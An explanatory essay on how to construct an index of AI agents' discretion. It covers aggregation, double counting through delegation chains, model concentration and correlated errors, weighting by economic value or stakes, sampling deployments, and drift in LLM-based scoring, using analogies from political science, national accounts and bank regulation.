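Political scientists have argued for decades over how to combine elections, civil liberties and other parts of democracy into one score. Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen reviewed the leading indices in 2002 and criticized how they combined these parts. The National Research Council's *Measuring Democracy*, a chapter written for the American government's foreign aid agency, draws on their review and calls the aggregation problem "unsolvable in principle". Many formulas fit the everyday idea of democracy about equally well, so people will always disagree over which to use.

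Some formulas are nonetheless clearly wrong for a given concept. *Issues in Measuring Political Regimes* (Schneider, 2010) gives an example in which a democracy needs both participation and competition. Either elections or referendums can provide the participation. Competition requires that every adult citizen may stand for office and that every party may take part. Country A has every feature except referendums. Country B has every feature except that it bars some citizens from standing. Each country has three of the four features, so both average 0.75, but only A is a democracy under this definition. The correct rule takes the lowest score where the concept requires every part, and the highest where one part can replace another.

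Suppose coders score a purchasing agent on four powers, giving 1 for each power it has and 0 for each it lacks. The agent may choose the supplier, the quantity and the delivery date, but a person must approve every order, so its average score is 0.75. If discretion means being able to complete a purchase without a person, the agent has none, and the coders should use its lowest score, 0, instead of the average. Adding scores across separate deployments is still reasonable, because one firm's agent does not need another firm's permissions to act.

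Democracy research also suggests that small changes in an index can be unreliable. The scores of two leading indices, Freedom House and Polity, correlate at 0.88 across all countries. But among autocracies from 1972 to 2002, the average correlation between their yearly scores was only 0.274, and for some countries the two moved in opposite directions. The National Research Council concluded that the indices could sort countries into broad groups but could not track modest changes in one country. An index of AI discretion could have the same weakness. Even if it gave sensible scores to email sorters and trading agents, that would not show that a yearly change of 0.02 was real.

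### When agents hand work to other agents

An agent may split a job and pass the parts to other agents. If researchers give each agent full weight as a separate delegate, they count the same authority several times.

National statisticians solved a similar problem long ago. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $40, the miller sells flour to a baker for $70, and the baker sells bread to households for $100. The sales add up to $210, but households get only $100 worth of bread. Statisticians therefore count the *value added* at each stage, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. Here that gives $40 + $30 + $30 = $100.

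For agents, the equivalent is to count only the decisions that each one keeps. For example, a household might give an agent authority over savings decisions with a total weight of 100. The agent passes decisions with a weight of 60 to a second agent that picks funds, and the second passes decisions with a weight of 30 to a third that trades. The three weights add up to 190, but the agents keep decisions with weights of 40, 30 and 30, which add up to 100. If each agent has a score of 0.3, total discretion is 30. Using the full 190 would overstate it as 57.

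The analogy is imperfect because authority is not used up as wheat is, so the first agent may still be able to overrule the third. Handovers between agents also have no price that researchers could use to divide the weight. A simpler method is to treat all agents serving one principal for one purpose as a single deployment, and to score what the group may do without involving a person.

Scoring the group also works when one AI system approves another's work. If a second agent has to approve every order from a purchasing agent, the purchasing agent has little discretion by itself. But the two together can spend the firm's money without asking a person, so a score for how much people have delegated should be high. Grouping is harder when a household's agent hires a research agent from another company. Both companies may then report the same decisions, and researchers would need a record of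 what each agent passed to the other to avoid counting them twice.

### A thousand agents that run on one model

Even a correct total leaves out whether the agents' mistakes are independent of each other. Suppose a thousand agents each manage one household's savings, and each has a 1% chance of losing them in a bad trade this year. If their mistakes are independent, about ten households lose their savings, and thirty losses would be extremely unlikely. If all the agents run on one model and make exactly the same mistakes, there is a 99% chance that no household loses its savings and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The discretion scores and the expected number of losses are the same in both cases.

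Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared market shares. Applied to AI, it would be

H = Σ sₘ²

where sₘ is the share of total discretion held by agents that run on model m. If three models have 50%, 30% and 20%, then H = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Its inverse, 1 ÷ H, is about 2.6, which is the number of equally large models that would give the same concentration. The number of agents drops out completely. A thousand independent delegates of equal weight would have an H of 0.001.

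But different models may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed that figure. The paper cites earlier research that puts typical correlations between members of human crowds at 0.1 to 0.3.

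A standard formula gives a sense of what this means. When n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, a thousand forecasters are worth about 1.3. People are less independent than one might expect, since a thousand of them are worth only about ten at a correlation of 0.1, and about three at 0.3. So the contrast is real, but it is a contrast with human delegates who also share many mistakes.

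GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They agreed more often if they shared a developer or an architecture, or if both were accurate. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

To allow for this, researchers could replace H with Σ sₘsₙρₘₙ, which weights each pair of models by the correlation between their errors. With the same three market shares, a correlation of 1 within each model and 0.77 between models, the result is about 0.86, equivalent to roughly 1.2 independent models instead of 2.6.

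The exact figure is not very reliable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what researchers assume independent models would look like, and on which models and questions they include. Two models may both miss a question because it is hard, without sharing a flaw. Forecasting questions also give every model the same task, whereas agents in different firms see different information, which should make their mistakes less alike. An index would need correlations measured in the work agents actually do.

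Language models may keep behaving alike even when they would do better by differing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites coordination games in which they did so, while people learned to differ. In the paper's own freight market, where prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices, the agents agreed strongly on the first day, but how long their agreement lasted depended on the market's rules. A concentration figure would therefore be a warning about shared mistakes, and the damage from them would depend partly on how quickly the surrounding institutions reacted.

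Researchers disagree about how harmful it is for many decisions to rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many firms adopt the same algorithm, society can be worse off even if it is the best one available to each firm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes later evidence that systems built on shared components tend to exclude the same people. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions of a type makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. They also find that concerns about people's agency partly favour a single algorithm. Their doubts do not remove the risk that a thousand traders lose money on the same day, though they are a good reason to publish concentration separately, because multiplying it into the discretion score would build in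 a contested judgment about harm.

### One headline number or several series

A single number gets attention. Boulanger (2008) ends a survey of sustainable development indicators by calling for combined indices that could compete with gross national product. A dashboard of twelve charts is unlikely to compete with it, and politicians can quote whichever chart suits them. An official formula also makes the weights public, so people can criticise them. The National Research Council judged democracy indices harshly but accepted part of this argument, because without systematic comparison nobody can tell whether things are getting better or worse.

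It still preferred to measure parts of democracy separately, and it proposed thirteen. A combined score makes it hard to see which part caused a change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency with a single value, from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. The paper acknowledges that this value also does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

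The average also hides extremes. A score of 0.42 could mean that every agent has moderate discretion, or that agents with 42% of the weight may do anything while the rest may do nothing. Publishing the share of weight held by agents scoring above a high threshold, such as 0.9, would distinguish these cases. That share also remains valid if the scores are only rankings, because it does not require equal steps between scores.

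Once governments or companies have a target for the average, they can meet it without restricting any agent. Suppose that in the second year of the example, firms install email sorters with a combined weight of 100 and a score of 0.05. Average discretion drops from 0.42 to 0.33, although every existing agent keeps the same powers. The total rises slightly, from 126 to 131, so publishing both figures would reveal this. Firms could also manipulate a counted share by adding trivial decisions for people to approve.

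It is better to publish a separate series for each kind of agent first, then combine them into any headline number using a fixed mix of kinds. The total, the share of weight above the threshold and the concentration figure should appear beside it. If reasonable changes to the scale reverse the direction of the headline number's trend, the publisher should report no clear change.

Separate series help only if coders score each one independently. When the National Research Council examined Freedom House's seven components, every pair had a correlation of at least 0.86. The committee suspected that experts were basing all seven scores on their general impression of a country. A coder who has just read that a company gives its AI wide discretion might likewise score all of its agents too high, so coders should see each agent's permissions without the company's name or its other scores.

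## Weighting by stakes or by economic value

Congress passed about 320 public laws a year between 1877 and 1994, most of them trivial. The number of laws is therefore a poor measure of how much Congress did, just as the number of AI agents is a poor measure of how much people have delegated. In *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*, Clinton and Lapinski (2006) addressed this problem by estimating how significant each of the 37,766 laws was.

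### How Clinton and Lapinski weighted every law

They collected 20 sets of judgments about which laws were notable, from sources such as journals' yearly reviews of Congress, histories of each presidency and David Mayhew's list. They could not simply count how many lists each law appeared on, because the compilers had very different standards. One book mentioned only 16 laws from 72 years, while another list included 2,282 from about half a century.

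Educational testing offered a solution, the *item-response model*. Examiners cannot see a student's ability, only the answers, and a correct answer to a hard question is better evidence of high ability than a correct answer to an easy one. In Clinton and Lapinski's version, laws take the place of students and lists take the place of questions. Each law has an unknown significance z, and the probability that list i includes it is

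F((z − τᵢ) ÷ σᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the list's threshold, σᵢ is the size of its compiler's errors, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A computer estimates these unknowns together by finding values that fit the actual lists. One mention on a strict list can then count for more than three mentions on lenient ones.

The same model makes laws from different eras comparable. Mayhew's list and an earlier one had no laws in common, so nobody could tell whether they used the same standard, but other lists overlapped with both. Clinton and Lapinski also used the model to cover the 34,175 laws that no list mentioned, relying on features that tend to go with significance, such as how many pages the *Congressional Record* devoted to a law.

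The results look sensible. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 scores 1.86 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 scores 1.52, but their standard errors are 0.43 and 0.33, so we can't reliably tell from the scores which mattered more. A one-sentence extension of the Civil Rights Commission, attached to a bill for the relief of a soldier's widow, scores −1.49. Clinton and Lapinski measured each Congress's accomplishment by adding up the scores of its most significant laws. The New Deal and the Great Society stand out clearly. Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, also account for the importance of bills when they score state legislators.

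Researchers could copy much of this for AI agents. Insurers, safety engineers and trade journalists could each list the deployments they consider important, and researchers could use features such as the number of customers affected to estimate ratings for deployments that nobody listed. But the scores would not work as weights, because some would be negative and their zero is arbitrary. This mattered little in Clinton and Lapinski's work, because the top laws' scores differ so little that adding them gives nearly the same trend as counting the laws. The stakes of two AI agents can differ by a factor of a million, so their weights need a real unit, such as dollars or people.

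It is also unclear whether one scale of importance is enough. Clinton and Lapinski found that adding a second scale barely improved their model, which already predicted 98.6% of the entries correctly. However, the lists mention only about 2% of eligible laws, so always guessing "not mentioned" would be right about 98% of the time. Among laws on at least one list, the two scales gave detectably different values for 25%, partly because of how the test worked. For AI agents, economic value and stakes are obvious candidates for separate scales.

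### Wages, freelance prices and computing costs

Researchers can value an agent's work by what people earn for the same work. According to the trade site PPC Land, Anthropic valued each task in its March 2026 report on Claude usage at the median American hourly wage in the matching occupation, which lets the company follow the average task wage over time. But if tasks are weighted by hourly wage alone, a ten-minute letter and a ten-hour contract count equally when both match a lawyer's work, so researchers would have to multiply the wage by the hours a person would need.

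Work delegated to agents can be weighted by the price of the whole job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It uses a language model to estimate what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, with the estimates calibrated against real job postings. The estimated price of the average session rose by 27% from October 2025 to April 2026. It rose by 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing faults.

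These prices are rough, and Anthropic warns that the match between sessions and postings is "ultimately fuzzy". The company puts more trust in comparisons over time, because an error that affects every session equally cancels out. But if sessions became longer and the model tended to overprice long ones, the error would grow, and the estimates would rise even if the work stayed the same. The study also leaves out automated pipelines that run Claude Code without a person in the conversation, where agents may well have the most discretion.

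Agents may not have gained any freedom even if the 27% figure is exactly right. If every session's price rose by 27% while permissions and the number of sessions stayed the same, total discretion would rise by 27% and average discretion would not change. If prices rose faster for building than for fixing, the average would also move towards the score for building.

The amount of computing used would be a much easier weight to obtain, since providers already record the tokens that every conversation uses. Anthropic found that work conversations use more tokens when they match better-paid occupations. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. About 44% of the link between wages and tokens comes from the kind of output, because better-paid occupations more often need things like apps, which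 take a lot of computing to produce. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists, for example, earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. With tokens as weights, a question about whether two drugs are safe together might get almost no weight.

A worse flaw of weighting by tokens is that token use rises with autonomy. Across types of output in Claude's chat and Cowork products, the correlation between average autonomy and typical token use was 0.68. Suppose two tasks are worth the same, but one agent has a discretion score of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Weighted equally, the scores average 0.5. If the freer agent uses three times as many tokens because it plans and checks its own work, weighting by tokens raises the average to 0.65. Token counts also change whenever developers make models more efficient.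 They could help check economic weights but should not replace them.

Weighting by hours has similar problems. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This measure would therefore credit agents with about 86% of the company's work, although people still made its consequential decisions. It would also give a faster model half as much weight for doing the same work in half the time.

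### Why a share of GDP is not a share of control

Governments already publish a much larger set of economic weights, the sales of each industry as a share of gross domestic product. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that these shares have a precise meaning. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state his theorem as

change in economy's productivity = Σ λᵢ × change in productivity of producer i

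where both changes are percentages and λᵢ, called the *Domar weight*, is the producer's sales divided by GDP. Electricity production has a weight of about 4% in the United States. If AI agents made it 1% more productive, the whole economy would become about 0.04% more productive.

Domar weights add up to more than 100% because businesses sell to one another. If the farmer, miller and baker from the value-added example were the whole economy, with sales of $40, $70 and $100, GDP would be $100 and the weights would be 40%, 70% and 100%. The miller adds only $30 of value, but a small improvement in milling affects all $70 of flour. Sales are therefore the right weight for tracing the effects of a productivity gain, but they would double-count delegated decisions.

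Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy and holds only for small changes. Walmart has roughly the same Domar weight as electricity production, but as Baqaee and Farhi point out, losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage. Shoppers can go to another store, but a factory without power has to stop. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23% by Hulten's formula, and by 0.61% once they allow for the rising share of spending that went to oil. *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) shows that when sectors supply investment goods, part of a shock's effect arrives later, so shocks to two sectors with equal weights can have different initial effects.

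Sales can also overstate how much one producer matters. When a single firm fails, its customers can often switch to a competitor, so the damage may be smaller than the firm's Domar weight suggests. Switching helps less if all the competitors' agents run on the same model.

For these reasons, if agents do work worth 4% of GDP, it doesn't follow that AI controls 4% of society. Control is about what would happen if the agents decided very differently, which would be a large change. The theorem is also about productivity, and a plant can become more productive by installing software that follows fixed rules and makes no decisions.

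### Measuring what a wrong decision could cost

Weighting by stakes means estimating the harm directly. A simple version would be

stakes = people affected × loss per person × share of the loss that nobody can recover

Suppose an agent wrongly charges 1,000 customers $50 each, and the firm can refund 90% of the money. The stakes are the remaining $5,000. If an agent could instead delete the only copy of 1,000 customers' files, worth $50 each, the stakes would be $50,000. Each customer initially loses $50 in both cases, but the deletion can't be undone. A language model's 1-to-10 rating of a tool call's risk could not replace this calculation, because such ratings may show only which risks are larger, not by how much.

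The formula leaves out how likely the agent is to make a mistake, which insurers care about as much as cost. If likelihood counted, an agent's weight would fall whenever its developer made it more reliable, and the index would show people delegating less even though the agent still had all its powers. Reliability matters for deciding whether delegation is wise, so it should have a separate measure.

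To weight a decision by its stakes, researchers could estimate a loss that only one in a hundred wrong decisions of that kind would exceed. The formula should not use the worst imaginable outcome, because almost any email could conceivably lead to a disaster. Researchers would have little data for rare decisions, so those estimates would depend heavily on judgment.

Limits on an agent can also be counted twice in the index. If a firm removes a trading agent's daily limit, the agent's discretion score rises because it can decide more, and its stakes weight may also rise because it can lose more. To prevent this, researchers could base the weight on everything the decision concerns, such as the whole brokerage account, and count the limit only in the discretion score.

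### What happened when banks set their own weights

Bank regulators have used stakes weights for decades. A bank must have *capital* (funding from its owners that can absorb losses) in proportion to its *risk-weighted assets*. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50, so it requires half as much capital as a $100 loan with a weight of 100%. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks calculate weights with their own approved models, because the old weights were crude and banks usually know more about their borrowers than regulators do.

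The new rules also gave banks a reason to underestimate risk, since lower estimates meant they needed less capital. Regulators approved the models for different loan portfolios at different times, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's estimate of the firm's chance of default affected its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that they were 22 to 29% lower where they affected capital.

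Losses and interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk they were leaving out. The underestimation was worst for new loans, and Behn and colleagues did not find that banks lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply. The researchers compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

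Models built in good faith can also give widely different results. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) describes an exercise in which 30 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. For one mortgage portfolio, the average risk weight ranged from 5.2% to 80.2%, and the middle half of the banks ranged from 14% to 31%. The post expresses doubt that banks never game the rules, but says some disagreement would be expected even if they never did.

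Regulators responded by keeping the weights and adding checks. One is a minimum ratio of capital to unweighted assets. BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* announced another in 2017, which keeps the risk-weighted total from a bank's own models at or above 72.5% of the total under standard weights. Money and Banking also suggests asking banks for regular estimates on the same hypothetical portfolios and investigating banks whose estimates are consistently far below the rest.

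An AI index could adopt all three. Its publisher could set standard weights for broad classes of decision, show an unweighted series beside the weighted one, and ask companies to rate a common set of hypothetical deployments. Companies have less reason to distort their answers than banks do, because a statistical index has no consequences for them. They would have more reason once a regulator used the index to decide which companies need closer supervision.

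### When value and stakes disagree

Suppose a society uses AI for only two things, answering email and controlling an electricity grid.

| | Email | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Value of each decision | $1 | $50 |
| Total value | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Amount at risk in each decision | $1 | $10 million |
| Total at risk | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Discretion score | 0.3 | 0.9 |

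The two weighted averages are

- By value: (1,000,000 × 0.3 + 5,000 × 0.9) ÷ 1,005,000 ≈ 0.30
- By stakes: (1 million × 0.3 + 1 billion × 0.9) ÷ 1.001 billion ≈ 0.90

Both figures are correct. Most of the money spent on AI work goes to agents with little freedom, while most of the money at risk depends on agents with a great deal of it. Someone studying the labour market would use the 0.30, which is weighted by economic value, and someone worried about disasters or loss of control would use the 0.90, which is weighted by stakes.

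The two series can also move in opposite directions. For example, firms might loosen the rules for email agents, raising their score to 0.4, while the grid operator tightens its rules, lowering the grid score to 0.7. Average discretion would then rise from 0.30 to 0.40 when weighted by value and fall from 0.90 to 0.70 when weighted by stakes. A publisher that chose its weights after seeing the data could report whichever trend it preferred.

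The stakes-weighted average does not depend much on the exact amount at risk. If each grid decision put $100,000 at risk, a hundredth of the estimate, the average would still be about 0.85. But it depends almost entirely on the score for the 100 grid decisions, so if coders misread one grid operator's approval rules, the whole series could be wrong. The value-weighted average, by contrast, barely reflects changes in that score. If the operator cut the grid agent's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the average would fall only from 0.303 to 0.299.

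### Decisions without a price

Many important decisions have no wage or price. A parent might let an agent choose a child's school or decide which messages from relatives to answer. Anthropic classified about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and left them out when it compared tokens with wages. Researchers could value personal decisions at what a paid assistant would charge, but the fee for filling in a school application has little to do with how much the choice of school matters.

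Stakes weights can include personal decisions if researchers put a dollar figure on the harm. That creates a different bias, because rich people have more money to lose. An agent managing one investor's $10 million would count as much as agents managing the entire savings of 10,000 people with $1,000 each. Weighting by the number of people affected would correct this, but it would count a wrong bus timetable the same as a wrong eviction if both affected the same number of people.

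Political decisions are even harder to weight. If an agent removes posts from a social network before an election, the financial loss may be close to zero, and people with different politics will disagree about the political harm. Panels of raters could help, as they did with laws, if they include people with opposing views. Even then, raters would tend to notice controversial decisions. Clinton and Lapinski admit that their lists may include some laws because they were controversial.

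It would be better to publish political and personal decisions as separate series than to combine them by making up how many deleted posts equal one eviction. *Policy Substance and Performance in American Lawmaking, 1877–1994* (Lapinski 2008) supports this approach. It found that pooling Congress's laws from different policy areas leads to wrong conclusions about lawmaking, even when a measure of each law's significance is available.

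### Fixed or updated weights

AI may change the prices that researchers use to weight agents' decisions. Suppose agents make 1,000 translation decisions in the first year, worth $10 each, with a discretion score of 0.4. In the second year they make 2,000 with the same score, but competition from AI has cut the price to $4. If researchers multiply decisions by score and by each year's own price, total discretion falls from 4,000 to 3,200, even though the number of decisions has doubled. If they use the first year's price for both years, it rises to 8,000, which better describes what happened. Statisticians hold prices constant for the same reason when they measure real GDP.

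Fixed weights become outdated, however, and don't cover kinds of work that did not exist in the first year. A common compromise is to compare each pair of neighbouring years using the same weights, update the weights for the next pair, and multiply the yearly changes together. The categories also have to be narrow enough to distinguish small jobs from large ones. If every Claude Code session kept its October 2025 price, the index would miss the growth in the value of the tasks people hand over.

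Stakes need different treatment, because they can change while the price of the work stays the same. If a hospital dismisses the last pharmacist who could check an agent's doses by hand, a wrong dose becomes more dangerous, and the weight should rise from that year on. But if an accident reveals that wrong doses were always more dangerous than anyone thought, researchers should correct the weight for earlier years too. Otherwise the index would show a jump in delegation in the year of the accident, even though the hospital gave the agent no new powers.

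## Sampling millions of deployments

A weighted average needs a score and a weight for every deployment, but nobody could read the settings of millions of agents by hand. Researchers would have to score a sample or use software to score them all. Either way, they would have to decide what to count.

| Unit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | A product that handles email | Firms give the same product different powers |
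| Deployment | One firm's email sorter | Providers often cannot tell which records belong to it |
| Session | One morning's run of the sorter | Frequent users appear many times |
| Tool call | Moving one message | Long tasks appear many times |
| Decision | Whether a message is spam | People disagree about what counts as one |

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. Software is easier to examine than a deployment, but discretion is a property of the deployment, and such a score would miss an approval rule that a firm enforces elsewhere, such as in its payment system.

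Providers mostly hold records of units smaller than a deployment. Anthropic could study whole Claude Code sessions because it makes the product. It can't reliably link requests from agents its customers build, so for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) it sampled single tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that this method over-represents deployments that take many steps.

### How busy agents dominate a sample of actions

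Suppose one deployment makes 1,000 tool calls and 100 other deployments make 10 calls each. The busy deployment makes half of the 2,000 calls, so in a random sample of calls it counts as much as the other 100 combined. If it scores 0.8 and the others score 0.2, the average over calls is 0.50, while the average over deployments is 0.21.

The average over calls can also change when no principal has changed a permission. If the busy agent starts checking its own work and makes 3,000 calls instead of 1,000, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Researchers can correct this by dividing each sampled call's weight by the number of calls its deployment made, but this requires knowing which calls came from the same deployment, and the provider often doesn't know that.

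Large samples of calls also look more precise than they are. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 calls from each of 1,000 deployments. If the scores of calls from the same deployment have a correlation of 0.5, the million calls are only as informative as about 2,000 independent calls.

### Sampling with unequal chances

Researchers don't have to give every deployment the same chance of selection, as long as they know what each chance was. In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a formula that corrects for the differences. If πᵢ is the chance that deployment i enters the sample, then

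estimated total discretion = Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ πᵢ

where the sum covers only the sampled deployments. One that had a 1 in 100 chance counts a hundred times, for itself and for 99 others that the sample missed. The formula is right on average because a deployment that enters with chance πᵢ and then counts 1 ÷ πᵢ times will, over many samples, count exactly once.

If researchers select deployments with probability proportional to weight, they can estimate average discretion by taking the unweighted mean of the sampled scores. If n is the sample size and A is the total weight of all deployments on the list, then πᵢ = nwᵢ ÷ A. The weights cancel, so each term in the sum is Adᵢ ÷ n. The terms add up to A times the unweighted mean, and dividing by A leaves the mean itself.

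This matters most for rare agents with high stakes. Suppose a country has a million deployments, of which 999,900 are ordinary, with a weight of 1 and a score of 0.3. The other 100, or 1 in 10,000, run things like power grids and have a weight of 10,000 and a score of 0.9. The true weighted average is 0.60. A simple random sample of 10,000 deployments will contain one of the rare agents on average, but there is a 37% chance that it contains none. The estimate is 0.30 with no rare agents in the sample, 0.60 with one, and 0.70 with two, so it could double or halve from one year to the next by chance.

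Sampling in proportion to weight does better with only 200 deployments. The formula gives each of the 100 rare agents a selection probability of just over 1, so researchers include all of them and draw the other 100 from the ordinary deployments.

But researchers need a rough weight for every deployment before they draw the sample. Suppose a grid agent is listed as an ordinary email sorter, with a selection chance of about 1 in 10,000. Most samples will miss it. If a sample includes it and researchers find that its weight is really 10,000, the formula counts it as 100 million, about fifty times the weight of all the country's agents combined. A quick first pass over a large sample would help, for example by checking which agents have tools for moving money or deleting files. Researchers could then give doubtful cases a higher chance of selection in the second, closer round.

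Returning to the same deployments each year makes changes much easier to detect. If a sample of 1,000 has scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, the standard error of the yearly change is about 0.003, compared with about 0.009 for a fresh sample each year. Researchers would still have to add new deployments every year, or the sample would gradually come to cover only old ones.

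### Agents missing from every list

A *sampling frame* is the list or stream of units from which researchers draw a sample. Horvitz and Thompson's formula cannot correct for deployments outside the frame, because those deployments have no chance of being selected.

Each provider's records cover only its own customers. If firms with cautious rules switch providers, both providers' average levels of discretion change even though no individual agent's has. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger gap because a firm that runs one on its own computers may leave no record with any provider. Customer data can also miss the agents that AI companies use for their own research.

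To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic groups similar tool calls and automatically drops any group with too few calls or customers, so its results omit uses that only a few customers have. This can exclude high-stakes uses. If only five utilities let an agent control a dam, a sample weighted by stakes would be designed to include them, but the privacy rule would remove them from the results.

The possible error from a missing part of the frame is easy to calculate. If the frame covers 70% of the total weight with an average score of 0.40, and the missing 30% could score anywhere from 0 to 1, the true average lies between 0.28 and 0.58. That range is far wider than the sampling error in a decent study, so a publisher that reported only the sampling error would overstate the accuracy of its estimate.

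Even the 70% would be hard to establish. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Nathan Goldschlag compares estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9% to 78%, partly because the surveys define AI use differently. Researchers could avoid relying on providers' records by sampling firms from a government business register and asking each one about its agents. This would cover agents that run on open-weight models, but it would miss any agent that nobody at the firm knows about.

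### Scoring everything by machine

Political scientists have faced a similar choice between samples and complete coverage. Epstein and O'Halloran covered only 257 laws, partly because scoring laws by hand is slow. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) used software to score the laws of all fifty American states across the twentieth century.

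Their program finds the subject and verb of each sentence and applies fixed rules. "The Governor shall act" counts as a delegation, and a sentence that says the governor "shall not" do something counts as a constraint. For each state and two-year period, they calculate

delegation to the governor = (D ÷ M) × (1 − C ÷ M)

where D and C are the numbers of delegating and constraining statements with the governor as subject, and M is the number of all statements in the laws. Vannoni and colleagues could not draw up a fixed list of possible limits, like Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen, for fifty states and a hundred years, so they divided by M. This also removes the problem that longer laws automatically look more constrained.

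However, it makes the constraints almost irrelevant. If 2% of all statements delegate to the governor and 0.5% constrain the governor, the constraints only lower the score from 0.02 to 0.0199. Unsurprisingly, Vannoni and colleagues got similar results when they ignored constraints. For AI agents, recording which limits apply to which powers would also avoid this problem.

The choice of verbs is also questionable. The rules classify "the Governor may act" as a permission and exclude it from the delegation count, even though "may" gives the governor a choice and "shall" often doesn't. Similarly, an agent that *may* grant refunds has discretion, while one that *must* send a receipt after every sale has a duty. A program that counted only duties would measure how much work people give to agents rather than how much discretion.

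In blind tests, the program's coding matched that of human coders on more than 80% of a sample of delegations. A harder test used more than 150 European laws that another researcher had coded by hand. The program's counts explained 44% of the variation in the human counts of delegations, but only 6% for constraints. Vannoni and colleagues suggest that the European coding of constraints may have been subjective. Even if it was, an index of discretion needs to measure both delegations and constraints, and software that counts constraints badly would produce a misleading trend whenever the constraints changed.

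The trends look plausible. Delegation to governors was mostly flat until the Second World War, rose until the 1980s and fell from the 1990s. Constraints began to rise after the 1950s. Governors also received more authority when one party controlled the whole state government, which fits what Epstein and O'Halloran found in Congress.

Vannoni and colleagues also counted the phrases "governor shall" and "governor will". This gave higher counts than their program throughout, but the gap shrank over the decades, so the cruder method would have shown slower growth in delegation from the same laws.

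For AI agents, the best design would probably have software score every deployment and people score a random sample. Suppose software scores a million deployments and gets an average of 0.45. People then score a random 1,000 of them and find that the software's scores were too high by 0.05 on average. The corrected estimate is 0.40. This correction removes the software's average error, provided that the people can see everything that matters about a deployment.

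### When the scoring model changes

Language models can process far more varied text than fixed grammatical rules can. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2024) use them to measure delegation in legal texts, following Epstein and O'Halloran's definitions, and their system lets researchers use the most advanced models available. This is convenient for a single study, but when measurements are repeated over time, a change of model can look like a change in society.

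*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested how models mark essays and found that all five version changes it examined altered how severe the marks were. Agreement with human marks improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6, so the latest model does not necessarily give better scores.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. Mistral also became more lenient on average, but the loss of detail was a much bigger problem, as 93% of scores were the same. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 59%.

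The remedy depends on how the new model's scores differ from the old one's. If the new model scores every deployment 0.06 higher, researchers can subtract 0.06. They can measure the difference during an *overlap period*, in which both models score the same deployments. For example, the old model might give an average of 0.44 and the new one 0.50 in the same quarter. If the new model then gives 0.52 in the next quarter, the linked series goes from 0.44 to 0.46. Without the overlap, it would appear to jump to 0.52. But subtraction won't help if the new model ranks the deployments differently or gives nearly all of them the same score. Researchers would then have to keep the old model, choose another one, or score the earlier years again. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scoring calls to find out which problem a new model has before anyone relies on it.

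An overlap shows that two models differ, but to tell which is closer to the truth, researchers need a fixed set of deployments that people have already rated. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to mix such cases into the normal stream of work. The cases and their human ratings never change, so any change in the model's scores for them must come from the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a log for this purpose. Its example measures agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which is acceptable, and then to 0.53 after a later technical change, which triggers a warning and a recalibration.

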